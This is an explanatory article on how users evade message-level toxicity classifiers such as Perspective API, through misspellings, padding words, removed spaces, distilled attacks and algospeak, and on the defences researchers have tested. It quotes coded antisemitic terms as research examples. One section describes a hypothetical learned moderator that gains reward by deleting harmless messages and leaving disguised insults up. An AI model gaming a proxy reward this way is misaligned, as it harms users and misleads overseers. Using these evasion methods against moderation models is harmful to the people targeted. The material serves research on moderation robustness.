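# How users evade per-message toxicity scores, and what that does to rewards built on them

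## What a toxicity score is and how it becomes a reward

Websites that publish comments usually get more than their staff can read, so many use software to check them first. One common tool is a toxicity classifier, which takes a single message and returns a toxicity score from 0 to 1. A higher score means that readers are more likely to see the message as toxic. The site picks a threshold, and when a message scores above it, the site may delete the message, hide it, hold it for a human moderator or warn the writer.

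Writers can practice evasion, rewording a message so that its score falls but its intended readers still understand it. As early as 2017, *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* lowered one insult's score from 84% to 20% by adding a letter to "idiot". Other writers use algospeak, altered or substituted words meant to get past automated moderation (real or supposed), such as "unalive" for "kill". Some groups settle on a coded word, an ordinary or invented word that replaces one that would probably raise the score, and some people split a thought across several messages. Each method produces variants of a message, which have the same meaning and do the same harm but can get very different scores.

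A platform can also train an automated moderator with a reward that rises as toxicity scores fall. Users and the moderator then both have an incentive to lower the scores, and both can do so without making conversations less harmful.

### One message through Perspective API

Much of the research on toxicity scores uses Perspective API, a free web service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017. (An API lets one program send requests to another.) *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), a study of chatbots that talk to people who post toxic comments, quotes a Reddit comment that moderators had removed. It begins "How stupid are these politicians!!" and goes on to complain that only merit should decide who gets an opportunity.

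A site that uses Perspective sends it the text and requests scores for one or more attributes. The main attribute is toxicity, and others include insult, threat, profanity and identity attack. Perspective gave this comment a toxicity score of 0.83.

That number comes from a model that Jigsaw trained on human ratings. For *The fabrics of machine moderation*, Rieder and Skop (2021) interviewed people on the project and studied its documentation. They report that at least ten crowd workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation around it. According to Jigsaw's developer documentation, in a copy that ModsysML reposted, each comment had three to ten raters, and its label is the fraction who called it toxic, so six out of ten gives 0.6. Jigsaw collected millions of these rated comments, from sources including Wikipedia discussion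 pages and the New York Times, and trained a neural network to predict the label from the text. Rieder and Skop describe the result as a kind of statistical "if-then", in which certain words and combinations of words raise the score.

Each site decides what to do with a comment that scores 0.83. The Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*, an add-on for comment sections, would reject it, because it rejects anything above a threshold, 0.8 by default. Jigsaw's documentation describes a small team that would publish it, because the team publishes everything below 0.9 and reviews the rest. It also describes a large publisher whose moderators look at every comment but spend extra time on those between 0.3 and 0.7, where the model is least certain, so they would look at this one only briefly.

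A small change in the threshold can greatly change how many messages count as toxic. In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) counted toxic tweets aimed at Ivan Lewis, a candidate in the 2017 UK election. They found two with a threshold of 0.8 and ten with 0.7. Jigsaw advised against fully automated moderation because the models will always make some mistakes, but sites could still choose it.

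### What the score leaves out

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is both "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the raters' instructions were looser, and that meeting either condition was enough. The comment about politicians shows the difference, because it is rude but it's hard to picture another Reddit user leaving over it.

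Hartmann and colleagues also doubt the premise that toxicity drives people away. They cite an experiment in which people spent less time on a social media site after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds.

For evasion the more important limit is that the score is message-level: the software computes it from one message alone, without the conversation, the sender or the target. Perspective's request format has a field for context, such as the comment above, but the documentation warned that filling it in would not change the score. Two friends trading a joke insult and a stranger sending the same words to a victim for the tenth time that day get the same number. Human judgments do move with context. One study on Jigsaw's own research list found that raters changed a significant share of their labels when they could see it, in both directions. (The same study found that giving context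 to classifiers did not seem to improve them, so the fix is less obvious than it sounds.)

Harmless words can also raise a score. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reported a score of 32% for "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" and 3% for the same sentence with "French man". At a low enough threshold, the first sentence becomes a false positive, a harmless message that the classifier flags. Hartmann and colleagues also list abusive language that scored too low, such as a Hindi word that scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. They add that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a message, an undocumented limit. The model also changed, because Jigsaw retrained it without offering a fixed version that users could keep using. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) showed this change in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box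 APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* by rescoring old texts.

### What 0.83 means

Jigsaw describes the score in its documentation as a probability, so 0.9 means that nine out of ten people would consider the comment toxic. The score does not measure severity. In the same sample of Reddit comments, "Honestly fuck you for that" scored 0.93, while a much longer message that used a slur for someone's Indian parents scored 0.86. I doubt many moderators would rank the first comment as worse.

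Hartmann and colleagues also reject reading the scores as probabilities. They call the scores uncalibrated, meaning that there is no reason to expect 70% of messages with a score of 0.7 to be toxic. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a test set that was half toxic and half harmless, a mix very different from that of ordinary comment sections. Suppose a score of 0.7 does mean a 70% chance of toxicity on that test set, or odds of 7 to 3. On a site where one message in ten is toxic, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by 1/9, which gives 7 to 27, or a probability of about 0.21.

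Vidgen and colleagues found something close to this in real data. They took 1,000 tweets aimed at UK candidates, spread evenly over the range of scores, and had five trained annotators label each one. A score of about 0.7 matched a probability of about 0.2 that the majority would call the tweet toxic. This is close to 0.21 partly by luck, since one in ten was just a round number. Some of the gap between score and probability may also come from annotators being strict about what counts as toxic (the five disagreed badly, labeling anywhere from 12 to 103 tweets toxic). The scores still ranked the tweets well, with a toxic tweet scoring higher than a harmless one about 90% of the time.

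The score works fairly well for sorting messages but badly for adding them up. Vidgen and colleagues warn that a score twice as high does not mean twice the chance of abuse, and that a sum of raw scores overstates abuse because every harmless message adds to it. Any reward based on an average score has the same problem.

### Reach, closure and successors

Jigsaw (2021) announced that Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues treat that as the peak, but Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* later reported almost two billion uses a day, with over 1,000 partners and 18 languages. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 tested it as a baseline, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 29 used it to filter training text, and 18 were critiques.

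The service ends on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes this to advances in AI and reduced demand for a standalone tool, and offers no direct help with migration.

Some of the replacements are similar to Perspective. Detoxify, an open classifier, learned from data that Jigsaw released for public competitions. OpenAI runs a free moderation service with thirteen categories. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) compared both with Perspective on tweets and found correlations of 0.85 for Detoxify and 0.72 for OpenAI's tool, so a site that switches to either will still rank messages in much the same order. The forum software Discourse has its own classifier module, which can automatically flag posts that score above a threshold the forum's owner sets.

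Other sites are turning to language models. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which were built for moderation, take a written policy along with the message, and a general chatbot model can do a similar job. When forum owners asked on Discourse's support site what to do about the shutdown, they were advised to combine a general language model with automation rules.

A language model can take in more context than Perspective did, if the platform supplies it, but surface wording can still mislead it. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million news comments that crowd workers had already rated. Haiku flagged 22% of them, while the crowd flagged 7.6%. Among comments that the crowd called harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively.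 The study tested research instruments, not a live moderation system, but a platform that asked the same question about isolated comments should expect similar mistakes. Yue and Vance also had Haiku rate comments from 0 to 100 using Perspective's definition. A platform could divide that rating by 100 to get a toxicity score from 0 to 1, like Perspective's.

### From a score to a reward

A threshold applies to one message at a time. The score becomes a target when someone wants the number itself to go down.

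In the mildest case, a dashboard shows the average score of a site's comments each week, and a manager is pleased when it falls. A ranking penalty is a stronger incentive. The platform might order posts by predicted interest minus some multiple of the toxicity score, so that high-scoring posts sink without anyone deleting them. Writers then benefit from every reduction in the score, whereas with a threshold of 0.8 they gain nothing by going below 0.79.

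The strongest case is a learned moderator, a system trained to choose moderation actions (remove, warn, rank lower, leave) so as to earn a high reward. The reward is the number that training increases. The simplest one built on toxicity scores is

R = −(1/N) × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N)

where N is the number of visible messages and s₁ to s_N are their scores. R is the average score with a minus sign, so it can never rise above 0. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024) used nearly the same quantity, 1 minus the Perspective score, to train a text generator rather than a moderator.

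Here is R for a page with three comments: the one about politicians (0.83) and AlgorithmWatch's two sentences (0.32 and 0.03). The third row shows R if the writer respells the first comment and lowers its score to 0.20. The scores come from different versions of Perspective, so this is only an illustration.

| What happens | Visible scores | R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.83, 0.32, 0.03 | −0.393 |
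| Moderator deletes the politicians comment | 0.32, 0.03 | −0.175 |
| Writer respells the politicians comment | 0.20, 0.32, 0.03 | −0.183 |
| Moderator deletes the politicians comment and the "Black woman" comment | 0.03 | −0.030 |

Deleting a harmless sentence gives the highest R. Under the formula, removing any message that scores above the current average raises R, whether or not the message hurt anyone.

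### Goodhart's law

R uses the score as a proxy for harm, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people or systems optimise for it. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, trace the law to the economist Charles Goodhart, who saw monetary statistics stop tracking inflation in the 1970s after central banks made them targets. They also describe English hospitals that had a target for emergency waiting times. According to official figures, 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but in a survey of patients the figure was 69%.

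Hartmann and colleagues describe developers who used the Perspective classifier both to filter training text and to grade the finished models, so its errors could not show up in the grades.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which a proxy and a goal come apart.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example with toxicity scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
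| Regressional | Selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects its errors | Some of the lowest-scoring messages are there only because of a classifier error |
| Extremal | Selection reaches extreme cases where the old relationship no longer holds | A forum with an average near 0 may consist of one-word replies, and low scores there reveal little about how members treat each other |
| Causal | The regulator's own action moves the proxy and leaves the goal where it was | The platform masks swear words with asterisks, and the insults still reach their targets |
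| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the proxy | A user who wants to insult someone finds a spelling that passes |

These often occur together, and how much damage they do depends on the proxy's errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the simple case where the measure equals the goal plus an error. When the errors are normally distributed, the law is weak. When very large errors are common enough (a power-law tail thicker than the goal's), the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top values, so optimizing the measure harder makes the goal worse. This result doesn't carry over directly to toxicity scores, because they stay between 0 and 1. But evasion puts large errors among the lowest scores, where a moderator has the least reason to look.

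*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied language models trained against learned rewards. Its experiments were not expected to capture adversarial overoptimization, in which a model deliberately manipulates the proxy reward, because the models were too weak to do this. The users of a comment section are people, so they have been capable of deliberate manipulation from the start.

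A learned moderator differs slightly from a user because the platform gives it its goal, whereas users bring their own. Manheim and Garrabrant call it a cobra effect when an incentive of this kind backfires. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, about British officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them.

In two-sided gaming, users and the moderator both lower the score without reducing harm. They don't have to coordinate. In ordinary evasion, the moderator fails when a disguised insult gets through, but a moderator rewarded by R has almost no incentive to catch it. In the example above, the respelled insult stays up, and the moderator's reward is only 0.008 lower than if it had deleted the comment.

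## Misspellings, spacing and added words

Most people easily read "idiiot" as "idiot", but a classifier may treat it as a different word, or as no word at all, because of how it turns text into numbers.

### From letters to a score

A classifier splits a message into tokens, the units it works with. In the simplest design, every word is a token, and the model has a fixed vocabulary of words that appeared often enough in its training text. It replaces any other string with a single "unknown" token. "Idiiot", "st.upid" and a random string like "qwrtz" all become this same token, which carries no information about the insult.

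The model then combines its tokens into a score. Logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, gives each token a weight and adds the weights up:

z = b + w₁ + w₂ + … + w_n

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w₁ to w_n are the weights of the message's n tokens, b is a fixed starting value, and the second line squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose that b is −3, "idiot" has a weight of 4.65 and the other words in the sentence have weights of 0. The sum is 1.65 and the score is 0.84. If the writer adds a letter, and the unknown token has a weight of 1.6, the sum falls to −1.4 and the score to 0.20. (These weights are invented to match the drop from 84% to 20% in the 2017 example.)

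Added words also change the sum of the word weights. If "love" has a weight of −2, adding it to the end of the original sentence lowers the score from 0.84 to 0.41, even though the insult is still spelled correctly.

Neural networks may behave much like simpler models, although they combine tokens in more complicated ways. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) compared neural hate speech detectors with simple ones on the same data and found that the two kinds performed about equally well. They concluded that the networks had learned something close to counts of short sequences of words or letters.

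Many later classifiers have no unknown words in this sense. BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for classification, splits an unfamiliar word into smaller pieces from its vocabulary. "Idiiot" might become "id", "ii" and "ot", which have little to do with insults. A character-based model uses short runs of letters, such as the three-letter runs "idi", "dio" and "iot" in "idiot". "Idiiot" still contains two of these, so this kind of model loses less information about the word.

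### Nine sentences from Perspective's website

In 2017 Perspective's website let anyone type a phrase and see its toxicity score, and it offered sample comments on climate change, Brexit and the US election. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini and colleagues took nine of these samples and altered only the insulting words, by putting dots or spaces between letters, doubling a letter or swapping two. The originals scored 79% to 91%, and the altered versions scored 2% to 20%. The largest drop, from 86% to 2%, came from adding a single dot to "stupid" in one comment.

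The researchers could see only the scores, so they tried alterations until one worked. They needed this trial and error because Perspective was somewhat robust to random misspellings. An alteration that worked in one sentence also worked in others, so an attacker could build a dictionary of them. Perspective gave most misspelled and random words the same score, 34%. This would happen if it represented all unfamiliar words with a single "unknown" token, though the study did not establish that it did.

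The same nine sentences also produced false positives when negated. Adding "not" in front of the insults barely lowered the scores, and "Anyone who voted for Trump is not a moron" still got 65%. With a threshold of 80%, a site would have acted on four of the nine negated sentences and none of the nine disguised insults. Both errors occurred because the score depended heavily on whether the model recognised certain words.

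Nine hand-altered sentences can't show how often such tricks work. They were also easy cases, because one or two words accounted for most of the toxicity in each, whereas a threat made up of ordinary words has no obvious word to misspell.

### Correcting the spelling first

One fix is to restore the original spelling before scoring. Hosseini and colleagues suggested a spell checker, but warned that it might cause more false positives. *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks* (Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano, 2018) introduces a more specialised filter, which searches the message for anything close to a term on a list of toxic terms, allowing for look-alike symbols, repeated letters and stray punctuation. When it finds a match, it restores the plain spelling and sends the corrected message to Perspective.

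A test of the filter used 24 toxic comments from Perspective's website. A program made 1,000 altered versions of each at two levels of distortion. Without the filter, the average score fell to about 0.5 or lower for 18 of the 24 comments at the lighter level and 22 at the heavier one. With the filter, the average came within 0.03 of the original for 21 comments at the lighter level and 20 at the heavier one, and the largest remaining drop was 0.26. The filter roughly doubled processing time.

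The test favoured the filter. The researchers made its list by running every word of the same 24 comments through Perspective and keeping the words that scored above 50%, so the list already covered the insults in the test. An insult that isn't on the list gets through. The heaviest distortions were also hard for people to read, so a writer would gain little from using them.

All 24 comments were toxic, so the experiment did not measure how often the filter flags harmless text. A filter that ignores spaces can make this mistake, for example by finding "ass" in "as soon".

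A second filter, for the negated sentences, deletes phrases such as "not idiots" before scoring. It lowered Perspective's score for "If they voted for Hilary they are NOT idiots" from 86% to 25%, even though the deletion left the sentence ungrammatical. Meanwhile, Jigsaw was changing the model. Between February and September 2017, scores rose for the original comments and fell for the negated ones, though most of the latter still scored above 50%.

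### Seven detectors and the word "love"

Gröndahl and colleagues tested these tricks on a larger scale. They rebuilt seven hate speech detectors from four earlier papers, using Wikipedia comments and tweets. They then used a program to alter the hateful messages in six ways. Finally, they retrained the detectors with altered examples added to the training text, a defense called adversarial training.

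The table gives F1 scores for two of the detectors under five of the six alterations. F1 combines the share of hateful messages that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. It ranges from 0, for a detector that catches no hateful messages, to 1, for a perfect one. The character model is a logistic regression for Wikipedia comments and the word model is a neural network for tweets, so the table is better for comparing alterations than for comparing the two designs.

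| Alteration | Character model | After retraining | Word model | After retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.75 | | 0.70 | |
| Letters swapped | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Numbers in place of letters | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Spaces added inside words | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| All spaces removed | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 10 to 50 common words added | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

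Removing the spaces did the most damage. It turned each message into one long unknown word, and the F1 scores of all five word-based detectors fell to 0.01 or less. Retraining couldn't fix this, because the model learned each run-together message as a single word, which would help only if the same message appeared again. Removing the spaces from all text, in training and in use, fixed the problem for the character models and lowered their F1 by at most 0.03.

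A spell checker helped unevenly against swapped letters. It brought the word model in the table back to an F1 of 0.67, but another neural network, which had dropped from 0.69 to 0.23, only recovered to 0.43. Retraining worked well against added words except in one detector, where it made things worse. F1 combines missed hate and false positives in one score, so these results don't show how many harmless messages the detectors flagged after each repair.

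When the researchers retested the nine Perspective sentences, the altered versions from 2017 scored between 0.38 and 0.94. The sentence with "idiiot" was back up to 0.94, almost the same as with the correct spelling. Jigsaw had evidently updated the model. But when the researchers removed all the spaces and added the word "love", every sentence scored between 0.15 and 0.37. At the time, Perspective labelled anything below 0.40 as unlikely to be toxic.

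According to Gröndahl and colleagues, added words exploit a basic flaw in classification. A message is hateful if any part of it is hateful, but a classifier weighs all of its words together. They suggested looking only for hateful words and ignoring the rest. Adding "love" would then no longer lower a message's score, but the classifier would again miss the "not" in "not idiots". Perspective already reacted strongly to single words. In one of their examples, adding a swear word to "I love you" raised the score from 0.02 to 0.77.

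They didn't test whether people could read the altered messages. They thought readers could make out a sentence without spaces with some effort, and that a writer would accept this difficulty to get the message across.

### An attack learned from a substitute model

Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, automated the choice of misspelling and checked it with human readers. They could not look inside Perspective, so they trained their own toxicity classifier on 160,000 Wikipedia comments released by Alphabet, Jigsaw's parent company. With full access to this classifier, a program could calculate which single-letter change would most increase the classifier's error. They recorded the program's choices on thousands of toxic comments and trained a second neural network to imitate them. This step, called distillation, made the attack 19 to 39 times faster than the original program.

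The study tested the result on Perspective with 136 toxic comments. Changing an average of five letters per comment lowered the mean score from 0.9 to 0.67. For 42% of the comments, the label changed from "toxic" (above 0.7) to "uncertain" or "non-toxic" (below 0.3). The study counts all of these as misclassified, but a site with a threshold of 0.5 would still have flagged some of them.

Five annotators also judged 150 sentences, and none saw both versions of the same sentence. They called 89.8% of the original toxic sentences toxic and 87.6% of the altered ones, so the misspellings hardly changed whether people found them toxic. The altered sentences came from a slightly different version of the attack than the one used on Perspective, so the 87.6% doesn't exactly describe the comments behind the 42%.

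The attack's success also shows that keeping a model private gives limited protection, because misspellings chosen to fool one classifier often fool another. *TextBugger* (2018) had found the same when it tested its altered texts on several commercial services.

*All You Need is "Leet"* (Kahu and Ahuja, 2025) reports a higher figure, with its best alteration evading detection for 86.8% of hateful text. Despite its date, the paper describes Perspective as it was around 2019. By then the altered phrases from 2017 scored high again. For some heavily altered tweets, Perspective returned no score, only an error about needing more training data for the language. If a platform that computes R from the scores leaves such messages out or counts them as 0, the most heavily disguised insults don't lower the reward.

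### A version of Perspective that reads characters

Jigsaw responded with a model that has no fixed vocabulary. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes how the model reads bytes, the numbers in which a computer stores characters. At each position, the model scores blocks of one to four bytes and mixes them in proportion to their scores, so it learns how to group letters during training. A misspelling changes only the blocks around it.

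One test of the new model used English news comments in which each letter was replaced, with a chosen probability, by a lookalike such as "4" or "@" for "a". Some vowels were removed entirely. With no letters changed, the new model did about as well as the existing Perspective model and two others. At every higher rate, up to 50%, it did better than all three, but it still got worse as the rate rose.

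Further training on comments with 30% of the letters altered brought the character-level model back to its original level, an AUC of 86.0. AUC is the chance, here in percent, that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. A comparison model that uses word pieces recovered only to 84.5, 2.1 points below its score on clean text. So the character-level design and the training on altered text each helped, and they worked best together.

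The drawbacks are harder to assess because AUC measures ranking and doesn't show how many harmless comments would cross a site's threshold. On Jigsaw's own English test with ordinary spelling, the new model had an AUC of 0.977, slightly below the 0.982 of a word-piece model built for online comments. It did better in most of the other languages.

English-language sites did not benefit at first. Jigsaw launched the new model in December 2021 for ten new languages, leaving existing ones, including English, on older models that it planned to replace over time. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, tested Perspective after the update and still found "troubling shortcomings", though their benchmark mainly tests meaning, not spelling.

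### Misspellings that people actually write

In all of these studies, researchers or their programs made up the alterations. For *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected real ones by searching 18 million sentences from sources such as Reddit, Twitter and news comments for words that sound alike but are spelled differently. They found over 600,000 variants.

Their method extends Soundex, an old system for indexing surnames by sound. Soundex keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and turns the other consonants into digits, so "Smith" and "Smyth" get the same code. The extended version also recognises look-alike symbols, and the researchers kept only pairs that differ by a few letters.

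People's misspellings are more varied than machine-made ones. People repeat letters ("diiirty"), hyphenate ("de-pres-sion") and use capitals to add a second meaning ("democRATs"). Of the misspelled offensive words that *TextBugger*'s rules produce, 51.6% were used by at least 50 people on Reddit, and 7.1% appeared in a collection of 34 million news comments. For variants collected from people, the figures were 82.4% and 55.7%. Human judges also found that these variants preserved the meaning better. Machine rules can produce a different word, as when "dumb" becomes "dub".

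This variety makes correction harder. An earlier attack that used look-alike letters fooled classifiers based on BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, in 38% to 68% of cases, but in only 1% to 4% after a standard set of clean-up steps that included a neural spelling corrector. The attack with human-written variants still worked in about 74% of cases after clean-up. Spelling correctors are trained on common typos and designed for misspellings close to the right word, so a writer can defeat them by repeating a letter a few more times.

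Correction can also remove the insult. If a filter turns "democRATs" back into "democrats", the classifier scores a neutral word.

Le and colleagues also tested Perspective on 200 toxic comments. It caught 95% of the originals, 90% when they replaced a quarter of each comment's words with random variants written by people, and 82% when they replaced half. (They call this figure precision, but the sample contained only toxic comments, so the only sensible reading is the share caught.) When a program chose the variants to lower the score, and could also use *TextBugger*'s misspellings, the figure dropped to 12%. Someone who searches for a spelling that passes can therefore evade Perspective far more often than people who happen to spell oddly.

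The study tested two defenses. A classifier that uses only the sound of words cut the success rate of human-written variants from 71–82% to 2–15%, depending on the dataset. But when the attacker could also use machine-made misspellings, which often change the sound, the success rate rose to 86% on one dataset and 92% on another. Training BERT on misspellings from a separate collection of news comments was less effective against the human-written variants, 30–41% of which still worked, but more effective against the mixture, which succeeded 72% and 67% of the time on the same two datasets. The study gives no false positive rates for either defense. One weakness of the sound-based classifier is that its code leaves out vowels, so "shot" and "shit" get the same code.

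People sometimes misspell words without trying to evade detection. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), a searchable database of human-written misspellings, does not require that a text fool a classifier to count as altered. Some people write "diiirty" for emphasis on sites with no automated moderation, so a count of odd spellings would overstate evasion.

### How newer models do

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) made it possible to compare models on the same altered sentences. It is a set of 3,728 short English test messages in 29 groups, each testing one ability. Five groups contain hateful sentences with altered spelling, such as missing letters or "sh1t". Others contain harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as a person quoting a hateful remark to condemn it. Five annotators checked every message, and the final set includes only those that at least four labeled as intended, so people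 could evidently read the altered ones.

The table shows error rates on four groups. The 2020 figures come from Röttger and colleagues, who used Perspective's identity attack score with a threshold of 0.5. The others come from *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), which gave three open language models several definitions of hate speech and averaged the results.

| Test | BERT (2020) | Perspective (2020) | Flan-T5 (2025) | Mistral (2025) | Llama-3 (2025) |
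| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate with missing letters | 41% | 26% | 19% | 24% | 6% |
| Hate with spaces between letters | 56% | 26% | 25% | 33% | 8% |
| Hate with numbers for letters | 52% | 32% | 22% | 27% | 6% |
| Harmless: quoting hate to condemn it | 73% | 84% | 85% | 77% | 94% |

Altered spelling seems to have little effect on Llama-3, but the model also wrongly flagged 94% of the messages that quoted hate to condemn it. A model that flags almost anything hostile will catch misspelled hate too. Similarly, Perspective had fewer misses than BERT on every spelling test, but it wrongly flagged 96% of harmless negated sentences such as "No Muslim deserves to die". The problem with negation was still there almost four years after it was first reported.

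The newest models are much more accurate on both hateful and harmless messages. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four language models of the kind companies use for bulk labelling on all of HateCheck in September 2026. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless messages, was between 0.953 and 0.966. For Perspective in 2020, it works out to 0.69.

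Altered spelling still caused some of the remaining errors. Hy4 Preview, one of the four models, missed 32 hateful messages about women, 9 of which had altered spelling. It caught the same sentences when they were about other groups. Misspellings may therefore reduce detection most where a model is already weak.

HateCheck also has limits as a test of evasion. Its alterations are simple, and newer models may have been trained on it, since it has been public since 2020. It has no misspelled harmless sentences, so it can't show whether a model has started to treat odd spelling itself as a sign of hate.

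Language models can usually work out which word a misspelling stands for. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) tested whether several models could give the standard spelling of unconventional variants. Most got every word right, and only one small model fell below 90%. A platform could therefore restore spelling without the list of toxic terms that the 2018 filter needed. However, the test used single words that nobody had chosen to defeat a model. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, reports that all language models tested so far do worse on misspelled text.

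Other writing systems allow different ways to disguise words. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the spelling tests to ten languages and had to adapt them for Arabic and Mandarin. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) pairs toxic and neutral Korean sentences with disguised versions of both, so researchers can also test models on harmless disguised text.

The largest recent test, *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is in Chinese. It splits characters into their visible parts, so that 加 ("add") becomes 力口, or replaces parts with similar symbols from other scripts. Two annotators who saw such forms without context recovered the original character 99% of the time. The researchers then compared the decisions of 12 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on original and altered versions of the same messages, in almost 177,000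 pairs.

After the messages were altered, the share of harmful ones that the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points. When a model had judged the original correctly, it judged the altered version correctly only 75.7% of the time. But overall accuracy fell by just 5 points, so the alterations must also have turned many wrong answers into right ones. Altering the words that mattered for the decision did more damage than altering the words around them. Some of the instability may come from the messages themselves, since annotators often disagreed about the correct label before agreeing on one.

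False positives rose too, by 4.7 points. Given these two increases, the alterations add more false positives than misses unless more than about 44% of the altered messages are harmful.

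## Coded words and algospeak

Some TikTok users write "corn" for "porn" or "accountant" for "sex worker". A filter can try to turn a misspelled insult back into the original word, but these coded words are spelled correctly, so a spelling corrector has nothing to restore. Readers understand the message only if they already know the code.

A coded word can also lower a score more than a misspelling does. In the earlier example with invented word weights, "idiiot" lowered the score to 0.20. Replacing "idiot" with an ordinary word that has a weight of 0 would lower it to 0.05.

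Adding "accountant" to a platform's list of suspicious words would also flag people who are talking about their taxes. In *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023) ran into the same problem when they searched for 70 well-known algospeak terms. They had to discard videos that used a term literally, such as a video about swimming that used "swimmers" (a code for vaccinated people). They could tell the difference by watching the video, but a message-level score uses only the text.

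Some messages combine several codes. VOX-Pol's *Hate in Small Portions* (2026) describes an Instagram video from a local politician in the German far-right party AfD. Its text credits "an Austrian painter" with the idea that elites drink children's blood and asks if he was right. A juice-box emoji accompanies the word "elite". The reader has to know that the painter is Hitler, that "juice" sounds like "Jews" and that the blood story is an old lie about Jews. A classifier might react to the mention of blood, but the text doesn't mention Jews by name.

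### Kinds of algospeak

*Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026) cites a thesis by Dawson that sorts TikTok algospeak into three kinds: misspellings, emojis that replace words, and different terms such as "unalive". Other studies describe methods that don't fit easily into these three. The table combines examples from Zhao, Klug and colleagues, and *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which covers players of romance games.

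| Strategy | Example | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altered spelling | "seggs" | sex |
| Abbreviation | "SA" | sexual assault |
| Words that sound similar | "sewer slide" | suicide |
| Ordinary word | "accountant" | sex worker |
| Invented word | "unalive" | kill, dead |
| Emoji | a peach | buttocks |
| Group slang | "salty" | petty, upset |
| Omission | a caption skips a word that the narrator says aloud | the missing word |
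| Gesture | a bent wrist | gay |

Of these, altered spelling is the only one a spelling corrector can do much about. Evasion is also hard to count. People write "SA" to save typing and "salty" because their friends do, so the presence of one of these terms in a message doesn't prove that the writer was trying to avoid moderation.

### The life of a coded word

Most new codes never leave the group that invented them. In *Lexical laundering*, Benzoni (2026) followed several terms from 4chan, an anonymous forum, to larger platforms. Benzoni used about 305,000 antisemitic posts from more than 15 platforms, collected by their employer ISD, an organisation that studies extremism.

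The most openly hateful terms spread the least. One family of slurs adds a homophobic suffix to words for Jews, and nearly three-quarters of its uses were on 4chan. Benzoni says this is because nobody can pass these words off as harmless slang. "Gorillion", a made-up number that mocks the count of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, is more obscure. It appeared at a steady rate on forums for years, but its use on X rose sharply from October 2023, when the war in Gaza began.

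The term "goyslop" comes from a conspiracy theory that Jewish elites use unhealthy food to weaken everyone else. "Goy" is a Hebrew and Yiddish word for a non-Jew. Until the end of 2023, the term appeared almost only on forums. In late 2025 its use surged, mostly on X, and health video creators began using it when they talked about nutrition. One of them used it in 37 videos in six months, and a single post drew 205,000 engagements.

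Many of the newer users just mean "processed food", so the same sentence can be antisemitic from one writer and a complaint about school lunches from another. A message-level score has to be the same for both.

Codes also spread because insiders explain them. VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025) examined the comments under a TikTok video about a gesture that Elon Musk made at Donald Trump's inauguration, where some commenters were teaching others how to use far-right codes correctly. A code used to recruit people can't stay completely secret, and moderators can read the same explanations.

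Outsiders eventually learn these codes. By June 2022, a TikTok search for "sewer slide" returned a reminder of the rules or a crisis helpline instead of videos. To learn a code, a classifier needs new examples labelled by people who know it. If the labellers take "goyslop" for ordinary slang, they will label it harmless, and the classifier will learn to treat it as harmless. *Seeking optimal human machine collaborative practice in antisemitic terminology detection*, from a project that used human analysts and machine learning to find new terms, recommends combining the two because neither can replace the other.

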